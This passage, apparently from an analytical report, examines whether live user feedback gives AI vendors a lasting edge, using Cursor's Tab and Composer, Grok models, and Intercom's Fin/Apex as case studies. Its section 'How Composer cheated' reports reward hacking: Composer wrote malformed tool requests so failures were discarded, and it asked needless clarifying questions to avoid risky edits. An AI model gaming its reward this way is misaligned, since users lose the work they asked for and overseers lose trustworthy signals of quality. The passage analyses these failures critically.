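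To see how the formula works, suppose the model has only one parameter, q, the probability that it shows a certain suggestion rather than nothing. The average reward is q(p − 0.25), so it changes with q at the rate p − 0.25. The formula gives the same answer because the suggestion appears a fraction q of the time and each appearance contributes (p − 0.25) × 1/q on average, so the q's cancel.

They cancel only if the data comes from the model being trained. Suppose p is 0.4 and the current model shows the suggestion 10% of the time, but the log comes from an older model that showed it 90% of the time. The calculation gives 0.9 × 10 × 0.15 = 1.35 instead of 0.15, a step nine times too large. Engineers can correct for this by reweighting the old examples, but the correction gets noisier as the two models become more different. An old log also can't contain users' reactions to suggestions the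 old model never made.

After each update, Cursor has to put the new version in front of users and collect their reactions to it, which engineers call on-policy data. Rolling out a version and gathering the data for the next step takes 1.5 to 2 hours. This is online reinforcement learning, in which the model trains continually on data from the live product. Jackson and his co-authors contrast it with the usual practice among model providers of training on fixed datasets or paid labelling and releasing a new model every few months.

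### What the loop did for Tab

The resulting model makes 21% fewer suggestions than its predecessor, and users accept them at a 28% higher rate. The number of accepted suggestions therefore rose by only about 1% (0.79 × 1.28 = 1.01), and nearly all of the gain comes from fewer rejected suggestions. Cursor doesn't give the underlying accept rate, but suppose users had accepted 25 of every 100 suggestions from the previous model. In the same situations, the new model would make 79 suggestions, and users would accept about 25 and reject 54, down from 75.

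The improvement is greater than the 1% figure implies. Cursor could have made fewer suggestions by hiding the least certain ones, but it would normally have lost some that users wanted. Tab made a fifth fewer suggestions without reducing total acceptances, so it must have got better at predicting what users want or at writing it. It is harder to tell how much of this is due to online learning, because the two finished models being compared may differ in other ways. The figures also don't account for accepted suggestions that users later deleted.

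Cursor's traffic would put a rival with a tenth as much at a disadvantage, but wouldn't shut it out. If requests arrived evenly through the day, one cycle would cover 25 to 33 million of them. The rival would need 15 to 20 hours to collect that many, so it could make about one model update a day using the same amount of data, while Cursor makes twelve or more.

Because this method needs fresh data, Cursor's advantage differs from the one in Hagiu and Wright's model, where a firm's lead depends on how many customers it has learned from so far. Cursor keeps what it has learned in Tab's parameters, but its old logs soon lose most of their value for this method. A newcomer needs many people using its product now rather than years of records, and a leader that loses its users can't keep improving this way.

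### From single edits to whole tasks

Given an instruction, Composer reads files, runs commands and edits code in several places. Laboratories mostly train such agents in simulated environments, copies of a software project where the agent can try a task and a program can check the result. This works well for code because a computer is easy to copy. Jackson, Trapani and colleagues point out in *Improving Composer through real-time RL* that the person using the computer is much harder to imitate. Researchers are building models that imitate users, but an agent trained on them also learns from those models' mistakes.

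Cursor therefore adds training on real sessions. Software in the editor records how people respond to what Composer does, and Cursor turns billions of tokens (words or pieces of words) from these interactions into rewards. It uses the rewards to adjust the model's parameters, then tests the new version, including on its own benchmark, CursorBench, to check that nothing important got worse. If the results are good, Cursor releases the new version to users. The cycle takes about five hours.

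The tests are necessary because user reactions are so noisy. Cursor needs large batches of data to see any progress, and a misleading batch could make the model worse. Because the cycle is short, nearly all of the data comes from the current version of the model. The engineers say older data would increase the risk of pushing a behaviour past the point where it helps.

Cursor measured the effect with an A/B test, which gave some users the new version and others the old one, without letting them choose. The test used Composer 1.5 behind Auto, the setting in which Cursor picks the model. With the new version, agent edits that stayed in the code rose by 2.28%, dissatisfied follow-up messages fell by 3.13%, and the wait for a response fell by 10.3%.

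These gains are modest, and Cursor gives neither the starting rates nor margins of error. It also doesn't say how many training cycles produced them. A 2% gain would be impressive after a day of training but not after three months. The first two measures are probably close to what the training rewards. If so, gains on them show that the training worked as intended, but they are weaker evidence that the software got better.

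Many companies smaller than Cursor could collect enough data to detect improvements like these. If 70% of edits had survived before, a rise of 2.28% would bring the figure to 71.6%, and an ordinary statistical test could reliably detect that change with about 13,000 edits in each group. But producing the improvement takes far more data than measuring it, and Cursor processes billions of tokens in every cycle.

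### How Composer cheated

Composer twice learned to protect its score without doing better work. Both times, the cause was a flaw in how Cursor turned behaviour into reward.

An agent uses tools, such as a command to open a file, by writing a request in a fixed format. Cursor at first discarded any training example that contained a malformed request. Composer learned to write malformed requests when it was likely to fail at a task, because discarded examples earned no negative reward.

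A hypothetical example shows why training favored broken requests. Suppose success gets a reward of +1 and failure gets −1, and Composer succeeds at a certain hard task one time in five. An honest attempt then gets an average reward of 0.2 − 0.8 = −0.6. Cursor discards examples with broken requests, which is equivalent to giving them a reward of 0, so a broken request is better than an honest attempt. Tab can also get 0 by showing nothing, but the engineers included that option deliberately because showing nothing is often right. For Composer, they created it by accident while cleaning their data. They fixed the problem by counting broken requests as failures. In the example, a broken request would then get −1, making an honest attempt the better choice again.

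The other hack was harder to spot because it relied on clarifying questions, which Cursor wants Composer to ask when an instruction is ambiguous. Part of Composer's reward came from the edits it made, and it could not lose points for code it had not written, so it began asking questions to put off risky edits. The reward never made asking another question a worse choice than going ahead, and without a fix, the share of responses with edits would have dropped steeply. Cursor noticed this while monitoring the model and changed the reward function until the rate stabilised, but it hasn't published the new formula.

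Jackson and colleagues argue that reward hacking is a bigger danger in live training than in a simulation, because every step between the user and the reward can be flawed. They argue that it is also harder to hide, because a model that cheats in the product fails people who are trying to get something done, and they react, whereas a model that cheats in a simulation just gets a higher score. They write that if the reward truly captures what users want, raising it "by definition, leads to a better model".

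The argument depends mostly on the condition in that sentence. The extra questions may well have annoyed users, but their annoyance did not correct the model by itself. Cursor's staff had to notice the trend and rewrite the reward. Staff are most likely to catch hacks that make the product visibly worse. A hack that people like is more dangerous, as OpenAI found with GPT-4o in April 2025. People also overlook problems in code. An edit with a security hole can stay in a project for years, and a measure based on surviving edits will count it as a success that whole time.

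### When the user comes back hours later

Most sessions with Composer are short, and Cursor usually gets the user's reaction within an hour of proposing an edit. Its engineers expect feedback to become less frequent but clearer as agents work in the background for hours at a time, because users will judge a finished result instead of a single edit. A programmer who rejects an edit may have changed her mind about the approach. If she tests a finished feature and keeps it, there is less doubt that the agent did what she wanted.

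Even when the user's verdict is clearer, it is still hard to tell which steps led to it. If an agent took 200 steps before the user looked, the simplest policy gradient gives all 200 the same reward, including mistakes the agent later fixed. Training can separate the good steps from the bad only by averaging over many tasks, and there are now fewer of them.

Delayed feedback is also a problem. If a developer starts a job in the evening and looks at it twelve hours later, Cursor will have replaced the model that did the work at least twice on a five-hour cycle. It must either update less often or accept data from older versions, with the distortions described above. Producing a new model several times a day is most valuable when users respond quickly, so that advantage will shrink if agents' tasks keep getting longer. Cursor says it is adapting the method to these slower sessions.

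Cursor is also exploring versions of Composer for particular organisations or kinds of work. Real sessions are well suited to this because they already show how a company's programmers write code. A model fitted to one firm would learn from that firm's sessions as well as from other users', and the firm would have more to lose by switching to another editor. But Cursor promises customers on its enterprise plan that neither it nor its model suppliers will train on their data, so a large company would have to agree to different terms.

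### What SpaceX paid for

SpaceX had merged with xAI, Musk's AI company and the maker of the Grok models, early in 2026. That April it agreed to supply Cursor with computing power and received an option to buy the company at a $60 billion valuation. If it chose not to buy, it would have to pay $10 billion, made up of a $1.5 billion termination fee and $8.5 billion for services. SpaceX signed a binding agreement in June, just after its stock market listing, as reported in The Next Web's *SpaceX makes its $60bn Cursor takeover official, days after its record IPO*. The purchase closed in August.

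SpaceX stated most clearly what it wanted from Cursor in its *S-1/A*, the amended prospectus it filed with the US securities regulator in June. The filing describes Cursor as a source of "valuable developer interaction data", such as developers' prompts, rounds of revision and decisions about software architecture. SpaceX expected access to this data to improve its models, including Grok. It considered coding an especially good field for AI because the data is well structured, feedback is quick and a program can verify results. The same passage gives other reasons for the deal, including steady demand for computing and a way to put SpaceX's models in front of developers.

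The sentence about Grok is a forecast in a prospectus, which a company writes to sell shares. It is good evidence that SpaceX valued the data, but little evidence of how much the data turned out to be worth.

PitchBook's *SpaceX x Cursor 60 billion more reasons to question the AI thesis* (2026), written before SpaceX used its option to buy Cursor, names three things that SpaceX was paying for: Cursor's model, its "data flywheel" (another name for the feedback loop) and its distribution. The $60 billion price was about 30 times Cursor's yearly revenue of $2 billion, but Cursor was reportedly already raising money at a value of $50 billion without SpaceX. PitchBook treats the other $10 billion as a premium for making sure that the joint model training worked. On this account, investors would have paid most of the price for the business as it stood. Nobody has separated the value of the data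 from that of the customers who produce it.

Morningstar's *SpaceX* instead emphasizes people, describing the purchase as a quick way to get a team that can refine Grok for coding. Morningstar lowered its estimate of SpaceX's value by only a dollar, to $62 a share, and considers the shares overpriced. If Morningstar is right, paying $60 billion in shares cost SpaceX less than paying $60 billion in cash would have.

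In its announcement of the completed sale, Cursor (2026) says that access to the world's largest fleet of GPUs (the chips used to train AI) will let it build stronger models that cost less to run. It doesn't mention data. This needn't conflict with the prospectus, since each company named what it had lacked. Cursor had the users and the feedback loop but too few chips to train a leading model, while SpaceX had the chips but a model that lagged in coding. If the feedback loop had been enough to stay ahead, Cursor would have had less reason to sell.

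SpaceX's results since then are of little help. Its AI revenue nearly tripled to $7.6 billion in the third quarter of 2026, and *SpaceX posts first operating profit as public company* (Gerut, 2026) lists the purchase of Cursor among several causes. Renting out computing power must have contributed much more. According to the prospectus, Anthropic alone had agreed to pay $1.25 billion a month for it, or $3.75 billion a quarter at the full rate. SpaceX owned Cursor for less than seven weeks of that quarter, which would have brought in about $250 million at the revenue PitchBook cites.

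### What went into Grok 4.5

The models that the two companies have trained together are a better place to look. The first, Grok 4.5, came out in July 2026, before the sale was complete. Its training included trillions of tokens of Cursor data, according to Cursor's *Introducing Grok 4.5*. The data covers existing software as well as sessions between developers and agents, so the model could learn how people work and how agents deal with files, tools and errors.

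This use of the data differs from the live loops behind Tab and Composer. Those loops need reactions to the current model, but a model can learn by imitation from any record of good work, whether a person or a model produced it. Old sessions are therefore valuable for imitation, and a newcomer with a million users today can't quickly reproduce several years of them. Cursor has not said how much of the agents' work in these sessions came from other labs' models. If much of it did, Grok 4.5 was also learning from the work of competing models.

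*SpaceXAI's Grok 4.5 scores 54 to place fourth* (2026), from the independent testing company Artificial Analysis, reports that Grok 4.5 scored 54 on the company's Intelligence Index, which combines many tests. This was 16 points more than Grok 4.3. On the Coding Agent Index, Grok 4.5 scored 76, level with OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and just below Anthropic's Fable 5, with each model running in its own company's coding agent. Grok 4.5 cost about $2.50 a task, compared with $5.07 for GPT-5.5 and $11.80 for Fable 5, and used less than a third as many tokens as either.

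But too much changed at once for anyone to credit this to Cursor's data. Grok 4.5 is three times the size of its predecessor, at 1.5 trillion parameters. Its makers deliberately broadened the training material beyond code to include science problems, research papers and other office work. Part of the improvement is of a kind that developer sessions could hardly have produced: on a test of factual knowledge, the share of correct answers rose from 35% to 52%. Artificial Analysis notes that larger models commonly know more. (They also tend to be more confident when wrong, and Grok 4.5's rate of made-up answers on this test rose from 25% to 54%.)

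Cursor's engineers also used reinforcement learning on synthetic tasks hard enough that even leading models fail at them. An engineer specifies a problem and how to check a solution, and large groups of AI agents then build, test and refine the environment in which the model practises. Some of these environments would have taken hundreds of engineers months to make. Cursor explains that as models improve, they stop learning anything new from familiar tasks. The same must be true of many ordinary user sessions, so even a large log of requests that the model already handles well is of little use for training. Sceptics of data moats predict this flattening of the learning curve.

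Cursor built recent versions of Composer on Kimi, a model that the Chinese company Moonshot AI lets anyone download. A rival can start from the same base, so whatever sets Composer apart must come from what Cursor added. Those additions include simulated tasks and a lot of computing power as well as user feedback, so it is hard to tell how much the feedback contributes.

A clean test of Cursor's data would be to train the same model with and without it and compare the two. Cursor reports no such test for Grok 4.5, so although the data probably helped, the size of its effect is unknown.

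### Rivals that never had this data

Competitors' results can show whether the data was necessary. Nine days after Grok 4.5 came out, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol led the Coding Agent Index with a score of 80, according to Artificial Analysis (2026). By then six laboratories, including Moonshot, Meta and Z AI, had a model above 50 on the Intelligence Index. Five of the six did not own Cursor, and three of those five were ahead of Grok 4.5.

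SpaceX and Cursor quickly joined the leading developers with Grok 4.6, which followed in August. Artificial Analysis (2026) gave it a score of 61, level with GPT-5.6 Sol and just behind two Claude models from Anthropic, at 63 and 62. This was 5 points higher than Grok 4.5 had scored little more than a month earlier, and the price was the same. Grok 4.6 did especially well at office work and customer service tasks that take many steps.

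For the next version the comparison comes from the company itself. Cursor's *Introducing Grok 4.7* gives these scores, in per cent:

| Test | Subject | Grok 4.7 | GPT-5.6 Sol | Fable 5.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CursorBench 4.0 | Software | 46.3 | 41.7 | 51.8 |
| DeepSWE v1.1 | Software | 71.0 | 72.7 | 70.0 |
| Terminal-Bench 4.0 | Long tasks on the command line | 37.6 | 37.3 | 57.9 |
| EEBench | Electrical engineering | 64.0 | 39.4 | 56.4 |
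| Harvey Legal Agent Benchmark | Law | 19.6 | 2.5 | 6.7 |
| HealthBench Professional | Medicine | 56.7 | 60.5 | 62.1 |

Grok 4.7 leads in none of the first three rows, where any large edge from records of developers at work should appear. Fable 5.1 beats it even on CursorBench, which Cursor designed. Grok 4.7's clear leads are in electrical engineering and law, where sessions from a code editor should help least. Grok 4.7 also has a larger base model than Grok 4.6 and was trained for longer with reinforcement learning on problems that take hours. These changes are at least as good an explanation for its progress as the developer records.

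CursorBench scores should be read with some caution. An earlier copy of Cursor's codebase accidentally got into the training data for Grok 4.5, which gave the model an unfair advantage on the benchmark. Cursor disclosed this, left the score out of its published results and removed the material from the training data for later models, but it couldn't say how large the effect had been. A company that trains on all the data it holds can easily include material from its own benchmark. Outsiders couldn't have discovered this leak, which is a good reason to give more weight to tests that someone else runs.

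Cursor's data could still be valuable, for two reasons. First, the strongest rivals have feedback of their own. OpenAI and Anthropic can see how developers respond to their coding agents, Codex and Claude Code, within the limits of what customers allow. Their success shows that a company can build a leading coding agent without Cursor's data, but not that it can do so without feedback from its own users.

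The other reason is that these benchmarks mostly measure whether an agent completes a set task. Models can also learn from user feedback when to ask a question, how much of a file to change, and when to show nothing, which the benchmarks hardly capture. The number of Tab suggestions that users accepted barely rose, for example, but users had a fifth fewer suggestions to deal with. An editor could be clearly more pleasant to use than its rivals and still score no better on DeepSWE. The best available evidence on this point is the A/B test of Composer, which found gains of two or three per cent.

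Coding may also be the field where private feedback matters least for raw ability. Tests can check whether a program works, so a laboratory can generate millions of rewards without asking anybody. Cursor did this for Grok 4.5, and its competitors can do the same. No such test exists for a tactful email or a good legal strategy, so vendors depend more on people's reactions in those areas.

### The price of joining a laboratory

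As an independent company, Cursor sold access to models from competing laboratories. Unlike any single laboratory, it could see how the same developers responded to rival models in the same editor and which model's edits they kept.

The sale has put that at risk. On 28 August 2026, two weeks after the sale closed, OpenAI gave notice that it would stop supplying models to Cursor. *Our decision on Cursor following its acquisition by SpaceX* proposes 12 November as the shutoff date and says OpenAI will provide no future models in the meantime. Its stated reason is that OpenAI can't be confident SpaceX will respect its terms of service. OpenAI points out that Twitter broke a contract with it after Musk took over, and that Musk admitted under oath that xAI had violated OpenAI's terms. The article it links to says xAI had used OpenAI's models to train its own.

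OpenAI also has a commercial reason, since Codex competes directly with Cursor. Whatever its motives, OpenAI used its control as a supplier over model access against Cursor, whose well-known feedback loop did not protect it. Developers who want OpenAI's newest models have to use other tools, so Cursor loses their feedback.

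## Fin: a customer service model set against general models

Vendors get weaker feedback from customer service than from coding. No automatic test can show whether an airline passenger understands the refund rules, so the vendor has to guess from what the passenger does next. Intercom, which makes customer service software, has trained a model on such guesses. Its AI agent, Fin, searches a client company's help articles, answers the client's customers by chat, email or phone, and passes questions it can't resolve to the client's staff. By June 2026 Intercom had renamed itself Fin.

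Intercom first used OpenAI's GPT to write Fin's answers. It moved to Anthropic's Claude in 2024, after comparing how many issues each model resolved across millions of answers, according to Fortune (2024). In March 2026 it replaced Claude Sonnet 4.0 with its own model, Apex 1.0. Nearly all of Fin's English chat and email conversations were soon running on Apex, according to Fin's *The age of vertical models is here*.

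Intercom built Apex by post-training an open-weight model, one whose parameters anyone can download, on records of Fin's past conversations. The company told VentureBeat that the model has hundreds of billions of parameters but refused to name the base, for competitive reasons and because it plans to switch bases over time. VentureBeat found the secrecy odd, since Intercom's chief executive, Eoghan McCabe, also calls the training that produces base models "kind of a commodity". Hiding the name protects little if any good base would do, but if the choice matters, some of Apex's lead may come from the base rather than from Intercom's data.

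### What counts as resolved

Fin's *Was that helpful?* (2025) explains that Intercom judges Fin mainly by its resolution rate, the share of conversations that Fin resolves without human help. Clients pay $0.99 for each resolution, so Intercom has to define one exactly. After Fin's last answer, the customer must either confirm that it helped, for instance by typing "Ok thanks" (a confirmed resolution), or leave without asking for more help (an assumed resolution). If the customer later returns to the same conversation for more help, Intercom cancels the charge. According to Sher's *Fin AI Agent reporting*, a conversation can also end as escalated, when Fin hands it to a person, or as abandoned, when the customer leaves before getting an answer.

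Assumed resolutions are the weak point, because they include customers who get a useless answer and close the window without asking for more help. Intercom's pricing page confirms that the client pays for these. When Fin detects frustration, it hands the customer to a person free of charge, but it has little evidence of frustration if the customer types nothing.

In *Fin's flawed resolution assumption*, a post on Intercom's forum, one client checked 40 tickets by hand (bosbeest, 2025). Intercom had marked 16 of them as resolved by Fin. By the client's count, Fin had not solved 9 of those 16, which would cut its resolution rate from 40% to 17.5%. (The post gives 12.5%, an arithmetic error.) The sample is tiny, comes from one annoyed client, and predates Apex. But Intercom's reply confirmed the rule behind the complaint: a conversation still counts as resolved when a member of staff steps in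 after Fin's answer, unless the customer has asked for more help.

### Turning outcomes into rewards

VentureBeat reports that Intercom bases its reinforcement learning rewards on real resolution outcomes and tries to distinguish customers whose problems were solved from those who are still frustrated. The article doesn't give the reward formula. The simplest would be 1 for a resolved conversation and 0 for any other, and a made-up example shows how this could go wrong.

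Suppose two models each solve 60 problems out of 100. With the first model, 11 of the other 40 customers give up silently and 29 ask for a person. Intercom would count the 11 as resolved and record 71 resolutions. The second model writes longer and more confident answers, which discourage people from asking again, so 13 customers give up silently and it scores 73. Training would favour the second model, although it solves no more problems.

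The same reward would also discourage clarifying questions, which Cursor's Composer learned to ask too often. When a customer never replies, Intercom records a resolution if Fin guessed at an answer, but not if it asked a question. A reward that copied this billing rule would teach Fin to guess. Intercom advertises that the latest version of Apex asks for clarification instead of guessing, so its engineers have presumably dealt with this. Rewarding only confirmed resolutions would avoid both problems, but many satisfied customers leave without saying that the answer helped, so the model would learn mostly from those who do say so.

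Training may also need scores for answers that no customer saw. The podcast Chain of Thought lists GRPO (group relative policy optimisation) among the topics of its interview with Fergal Reid, who runs Fin's AI group. In GRPO, the model writes several answers to one question, and training makes those that score above the group's average more likely. If four answers score 1, 1, 0 and 0, the average is 0.5 and training makes the first two more likely. But a customer reacts to only one answer, so the vendor has to predict how the customer would have reacted to the other three, and any bias in the prediction becomes part of the reward.

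The podcast also discusses why slower responses get more resolutions. People may trust an answer more if it seems to have taken some thought. Or they may have left before it arrives, and Intercom's rule could count their silence as a resolution. The resolution rate alone isn't enough to distinguish these explanations.

### What a lead of two points is worth

Intercom compared Apex 1.0 with three general models in what its *Never stop disrupting yourself; introducing the Fin API platform* describes as production tests. VentureBeat published the resolution rates, and the last two columns are calculated from them.

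| Model | Resolved | Unresolved | Cut in unresolved cases with Apex |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apex 1.0 | 73.1% | 26.9% | – |
| GPT-5.4 | 71.1% | 28.9% | 7% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 71.1% | 28.9% | 7% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 69.6% | 30.4% | 12% |

For a client with 100,000 conversations a month, switching from GPT-5.4 to Apex would leave staff with 26,900 cases instead of 28,900. Apex also answered in 3.7 seconds, 0.6 seconds faster than the next-fastest model, and cost about a fifth as much as using a leading general model directly.

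VentureBeat reports that Apex produces 65% fewer hallucinations (made-up statements) than Sonnet 4.6. The AI Economy's *Intercom Turns Fin Into a Developer Platform* (2026) gives the same percentage but compares Apex with Sonnet 4.0, the older model it replaced, which would make the achievement smaller. Hallucinations may already have been rare, since Fortune put the accuracy of Fin's answers at 99.9% in 2024. If one answer in 1,000 was wrong, a 65% cut would prevent six or seven errors in 10,000 answers.

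McCabe's best example is a large gaming company whose resolution rate rose overnight from 68% to 75%. Its unresolved cases fell from 32 in 100 to 25, which is indeed 22% fewer. But Intercom picked this client to illustrate its announcement, and the baseline was again Sonnet 4.0, so the example is weak evidence of Apex's lead over the best general models of the time.

Chance probably doesn't explain the two-point lead. Two groups of about 8,000 conversations each would be enough to detect it reliably, and Fin handles that many in about an hour. The measure is more doubtful, because the comparison doesn't separate confirmed from assumed resolutions. In the made-up example above, a gap of exactly this size appeared because two more customers in every hundred gave up. The comparison also leaves out the unnamed base model's score before Intercom trained it, which would have shown how much the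 private data added.

Resolution rates vary far more between clients than between models. The AI Economy reports that Fin's answering system resolves 67% of questions on average but 84% in the best tenth of deployments. Some clients get easier questions, but the 17-point gap among companies using the same models still suggests that a client could gain more by improving its help articles than by choosing a better model. Those articles are context data, which the client owns and can give to any vendor.

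Private data may also help more in finding the right article than in writing the answer. Fin fine-tuned a retrieval model on its own support data, and its engineers were surprised when the model beat others by a wide margin. The AI Economy reports that the model's precision, the share of retrieved passages that are relevant, was 20 percentage points higher than that of a leading retrieval model. This won't raise the resolution rate by 20 points, because a good answering model can ignore some irrelevant passages.

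### Whether the lead lasts

Intercom says Fin's average resolution rate had been rising by about 1% a month, so a two-point lead is roughly two months of progress at that rate. The lead looks larger in VentureBeat's comparison, which describes it as wider than the usual gap between one generation of leading general models and the next. If so, the laboratories would need more than one new generation to catch up, and Intercom could retrain Apex in the meantime.

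It has since done so. According to Fin's description of its models, Apex 2.0 produces 8.6% more confirmed resolutions than Apex 1.0 and 16.5% fewer hallucinations. Confirmed resolutions are better evidence than assumed ones because the customer has responded positively. However, the 8.6% can't be added to the 73.1%, which includes assumed resolutions. If 30 in 100 conversations had previously ended in confirmation, an 8.6% increase would raise that number to about 32.6, and some of the extra ones might previously have counted as assumed. Apex 2.0 has a stronger base as well as new training data, so the gain doesn't show how much the data alone contributed.

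Fin compares Apex 2.0 only with its predecessor, although the laboratories have released much stronger models since GPT-5.4. But it compares a related model, Apex for Procedures, with Claude Sonnet 5, the best general model it tried for multi-step work such as following a client's refund rules. Apex for Procedures got 15% more confirmed resolutions and 37% fewer hallucinations. This is the best sign that Intercom's training still adds something as general models improve, though vendors choose which comparisons to publish.

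An earlier specialised model lost its lead quickly. In 2023 the financial information company Bloomberg announced BloombergGPT, which it had trained from scratch on its own archive of financial documents mixed with general text. In a talk reported by Knowledge at Wharton, Kartik Hosanagar, a professor at the Wharton business school, pointed out that BloombergGPT beat GPT-3 on financial tasks at release but fell behind GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 within a year. The lead may have been even shorter, because OpenAI had released GPT-4 about two weeks before Bloomberg published its model. General models did not need Bloomberg's large private archive because they had learned enough from public text and were good enough at using it.

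Hosanagar concludes that training once on private data isn't enough, and that a firm needs a product whose use keeps producing rewards. One reason, as at Cursor, is that old logs lose value as a model improves. Apex now handles many of the cases where Sonnet 4.0 failed, and only a company whose customers use Apex can collect the cases it gets wrong today. The articles and filings in Bloomberg's archive recorded what people wrote about markets, but not whether BloombergGPT's answers had helped anyone.

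The companies also built their models differently. Bloomberg trained one model on its data, so it would have had to train again to benefit from a better general model. Intercom can apply its conversations and scoring methods to each new open-weight base, as it did for Apex 2.0, so Apex can improve as the bases do. But its rivals' models improve too, and in Hagiu and Wright's terms, a better base leaves less to learn from customers.

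Hosanagar expects the advantage to compound, but he considers the loop strongest where software can verify an answer automatically. Fin's loop depends on whether people reply and what they say. Part of the remaining 27% is probably impossible for any model to resolve, because the help articles don't contain the answer or the client wants a person to decide. As vendors approach that limit, their resolution rates will converge, even if one has learned from far more conversations.

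McCabe expected Apex to give Intercom at least a year's head start over competing vendors such as Decagon and Sierra because, he said, they were only beginning to hire the people needed to train a model. Intercom's AI team had grown from about 6 people to 60 in three years. If the lead depends on staff, it will last only until these vendors have hired theirs, and they already run agents that produce their own conversations and outcomes.

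The methods are also becoming easier to obtain. Mercor (2026) used reinforcement learning to improve an open-weight model until it surpassed Claude Opus 4.5 on APEX-Agents, a test of 480 office tasks unrelated to Intercom's Apex. With a larger model, the same method raised the share of tasks solved at the first attempt from 16.1% to 27.3%. Mercor published the training script and the resulting model. A competitor using such a method still needs realistic customer problems and a way to score the answers, both of which Intercom's conversations provide.

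### Copying Apex through its API

A rival could also skip most of that work by distillation, with Apex as the teacher and the rival's own model as the student. The rival would write or collect many customer questions, attach suitable help articles, send each bundle to Apex and save the answer. It would then fine-tune an open-weight model to give the same answers. For a question x and an answer y made up of the tokens y_1, y_2 and so on, training minimises

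L(θ) = −Σ log π_θ(y_t | x, y_1, …, y_(t−1)), summing over t.

Here π_θ is the probability that the student gives to each next token of Apex's answer. The sum is small when the student gives that answer a high probability. The rival can train the student without seeing Intercom's conversations or which answers satisfied customers, because Apex's answers already reflect what Intercom learned from that data.

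At launch, VentureBeat noted that Intercom offered Apex only inside Fin, which kept the technology proprietary regardless of its base model. A week later, Intercom opened an API to Apex and its related models, with contracts from $250,000 a year. McCabe even invited Decagon and Sierra to license the models. Anyone could already distill Apex by putting questions to Fin on a client's website, but only about that client's products and one conversation at a time. An API buyer can choose the questions and the documents, and can automate the process. A contract can forbid distillation, but to enforce it the seller has to tell a distiller's requests apart from those of a busy customer.

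A model distilled from Apex learns Apex's mistakes too, and it tends to do worse on questions unlike those the rival asked Apex. It also becomes outdated when the next version of Apex comes out. Distillation therefore helps a rival catch up, but to keep up or get ahead, the rival needs feedback on its own model's answers.

Apex may have benefited from something similar. Doyle (2025) says in *AI model training and fine-tuning* that Intercom trains its models on logs of Fin's conversations. Before Apex, GPT and Claude wrote the main answers in those logs. If Intercom trained Apex to imitate the answers that had resolved an issue, it was distilling GPT and Claude, and customers were in effect selecting the training examples.

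McCabe's reason for selling access is partly defensive. He expects that AI will make software features easy to copy and that more of the value will move to the models, so he would rather compete with his own agent business than let others do it. Selling access earns money from the lead while it lasts, which makes sense if he doubts that secrecy would preserve it for long.

### Who gains from the pooled conversations

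About 8,000 companies use Fin, and Intercom trains Apex on conversations from many of them. Clients can opt out, and Intercom automatically excludes some, such as those with US health-privacy agreements. Doyle says Intercom removes details identifying people and companies before training and doesn't train on conversations handled by clients' human staff. In his announcement, McCabe credits the company's success to billions of data points from "human and agent" interactions, but this can be consistent with Doyle's account because McCabe is describing the company's evaluations, not its training.

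The usual worry that a client's data will help its competitors applies here, but the risk to any one client is probably small because Apex mainly learns how to answer, when to ask a question and when to bring in a person. The facts come from the help articles of whichever client is using it.

A client also gains little by contributing its data. Doyle warns that clients who opt out may miss some improvements, but clients can't choose which models Fin uses, and nearly all English conversations run on Apex. So many clients that withhold their data probably get the shared model anyway. If one average client out of 8,000 left the pool, nobody, including that client, would notice a difference in Apex. Each client therefore has a reason to withhold its data and rely on the others', even though all of them benefit from the pool.

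Intercom still charges clients $0.99 per resolution for the better model and keeps the savings from its lower running cost. Those savings may be worth more to Intercom than the extra resolutions. Fin resolves two million conversations a week, an average of 67% of the roughly three million it handles. Raising that rate by two percentage points would add 60,000 resolutions a week, or about $3 million a year at the list price, compared with total Fin revenue of nearly $100 million. Cutting the model's cost by four-fifths would save more than $3 million a year if the general model had cost Intercom more than about two and a half cents per conversation.

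Intercom's owners gained when Salesforce, the largest seller of software for managing customer records, bought the company. When it agreed in June to pay $3.6 billion, Salesforce (2026) cited Apex's results, the company's AI staff and its more than 30,000 customers. The sale closed on 10 September, and by then the company put Fin's average resolution rate at 76% (Dina, 2026, *Salesforce closes Fin and weighs a $2bn Listen Labs deal*). The price was about nine times Intercom's yearly revenue of $400 million, compared with about 30 times for Cursor, so Salesforce didn't pay as though no competitor could catch up with Apex. McCabe's reason for selling was that Salesforce could bring Fin to businesses much faster than Intercom could alone. The sale also put Fin under the same owner as the customer records that many of its answers depend on.

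## Slack and SAP: software owners who limit outside AI agents

Salesforce also owns Slack, a messaging service where companies keep years of discussions, decisions and files. Since May 2025, Slack has restricted what other firms' AI products may do with those messages, even if the customer who wrote them agrees. SAP, a German company whose software runs accounting, purchasing and supply chains for many large firms, introduced comparable limits on outside agents in April 2026. Both companies say they are protecting their customers, but they also sell AI assistants that compete with the products they restrict.

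### How a workplace search tool uses messages

Glean sells an assistant that answers employees' questions using material their company keeps in many apps. To explain why the company dropped a supplier, for example, the assistant may need to combine information from a Slack thread, a contract in a shared drive and a note in the purchasing system.

A tool of this kind does most of its work before anyone asks. It connects to each app's API and copies the messages and files, along with a list of who may open each one. It then cuts the text into short passages and computes an embedding for each, a list of numbers chosen so that passages with similar meanings get similar lists. The stored passages, embeddings and permissions make up the index. When a question comes in, the tool computes an embedding for it as well and compares it with every passage. The simplest score is

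score(q, d) = q₁d₁ + q₂d₂ + … + qₙdₙ,

where q is the question's list of numbers and d is the passage's. The tool drops any passages that this employee may not see and passes the best of the rest to a model, which writes the answer.

The alternative is a live lookup, in which the tool searches Slack when the employee asks a question, uses the results and then discards them. This is enough for a question like "what did Maria say about the Lyon order?", because Slack's own search can find the message.

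It works less well for the question about the supplier. Slack's search selects which messages to return, so if it misses the important one, the tool never receives it. The tool also has to merge Slack's results with those of other apps, whose search engines score relevance in different ways. With an index, the tool can score everything on one scale. It can also use connections between apps, for instance by ranking a contract higher because many people have linked to it in Slack. Some questions, such as which complaints have become more common this year, require reading thousands of messages, while a search returns only a handful.

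If Slack banned only live lookups, Glean would therefore lose one source of fresh material but could still answer from its stored copy. Banning stored copies removes Slack's data from the index, the part of the product that Glean built and customers pay for.

### Slack's terms of May 2025

Slack already had wide powers over outside developers. Its earlier API terms (Slack, 2022) barred them from using the APIs to "replicate or compete with" its services, let Slack end their access without cause or notice, and capped Slack's liability at $100. But those terms didn't mention AI training or stored copies of messages, and search companies built their indexes while the terms were in force.

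Slack's API terms of 29 May 2025 forbid outside developers from exporting messages in bulk, keeping long-term copies of them, or training large language models on data they get through the APIs. Approved apps can instead use the Real-Time Search API to search Slack live with the permissions of the employee who asked, but they can't keep the results.

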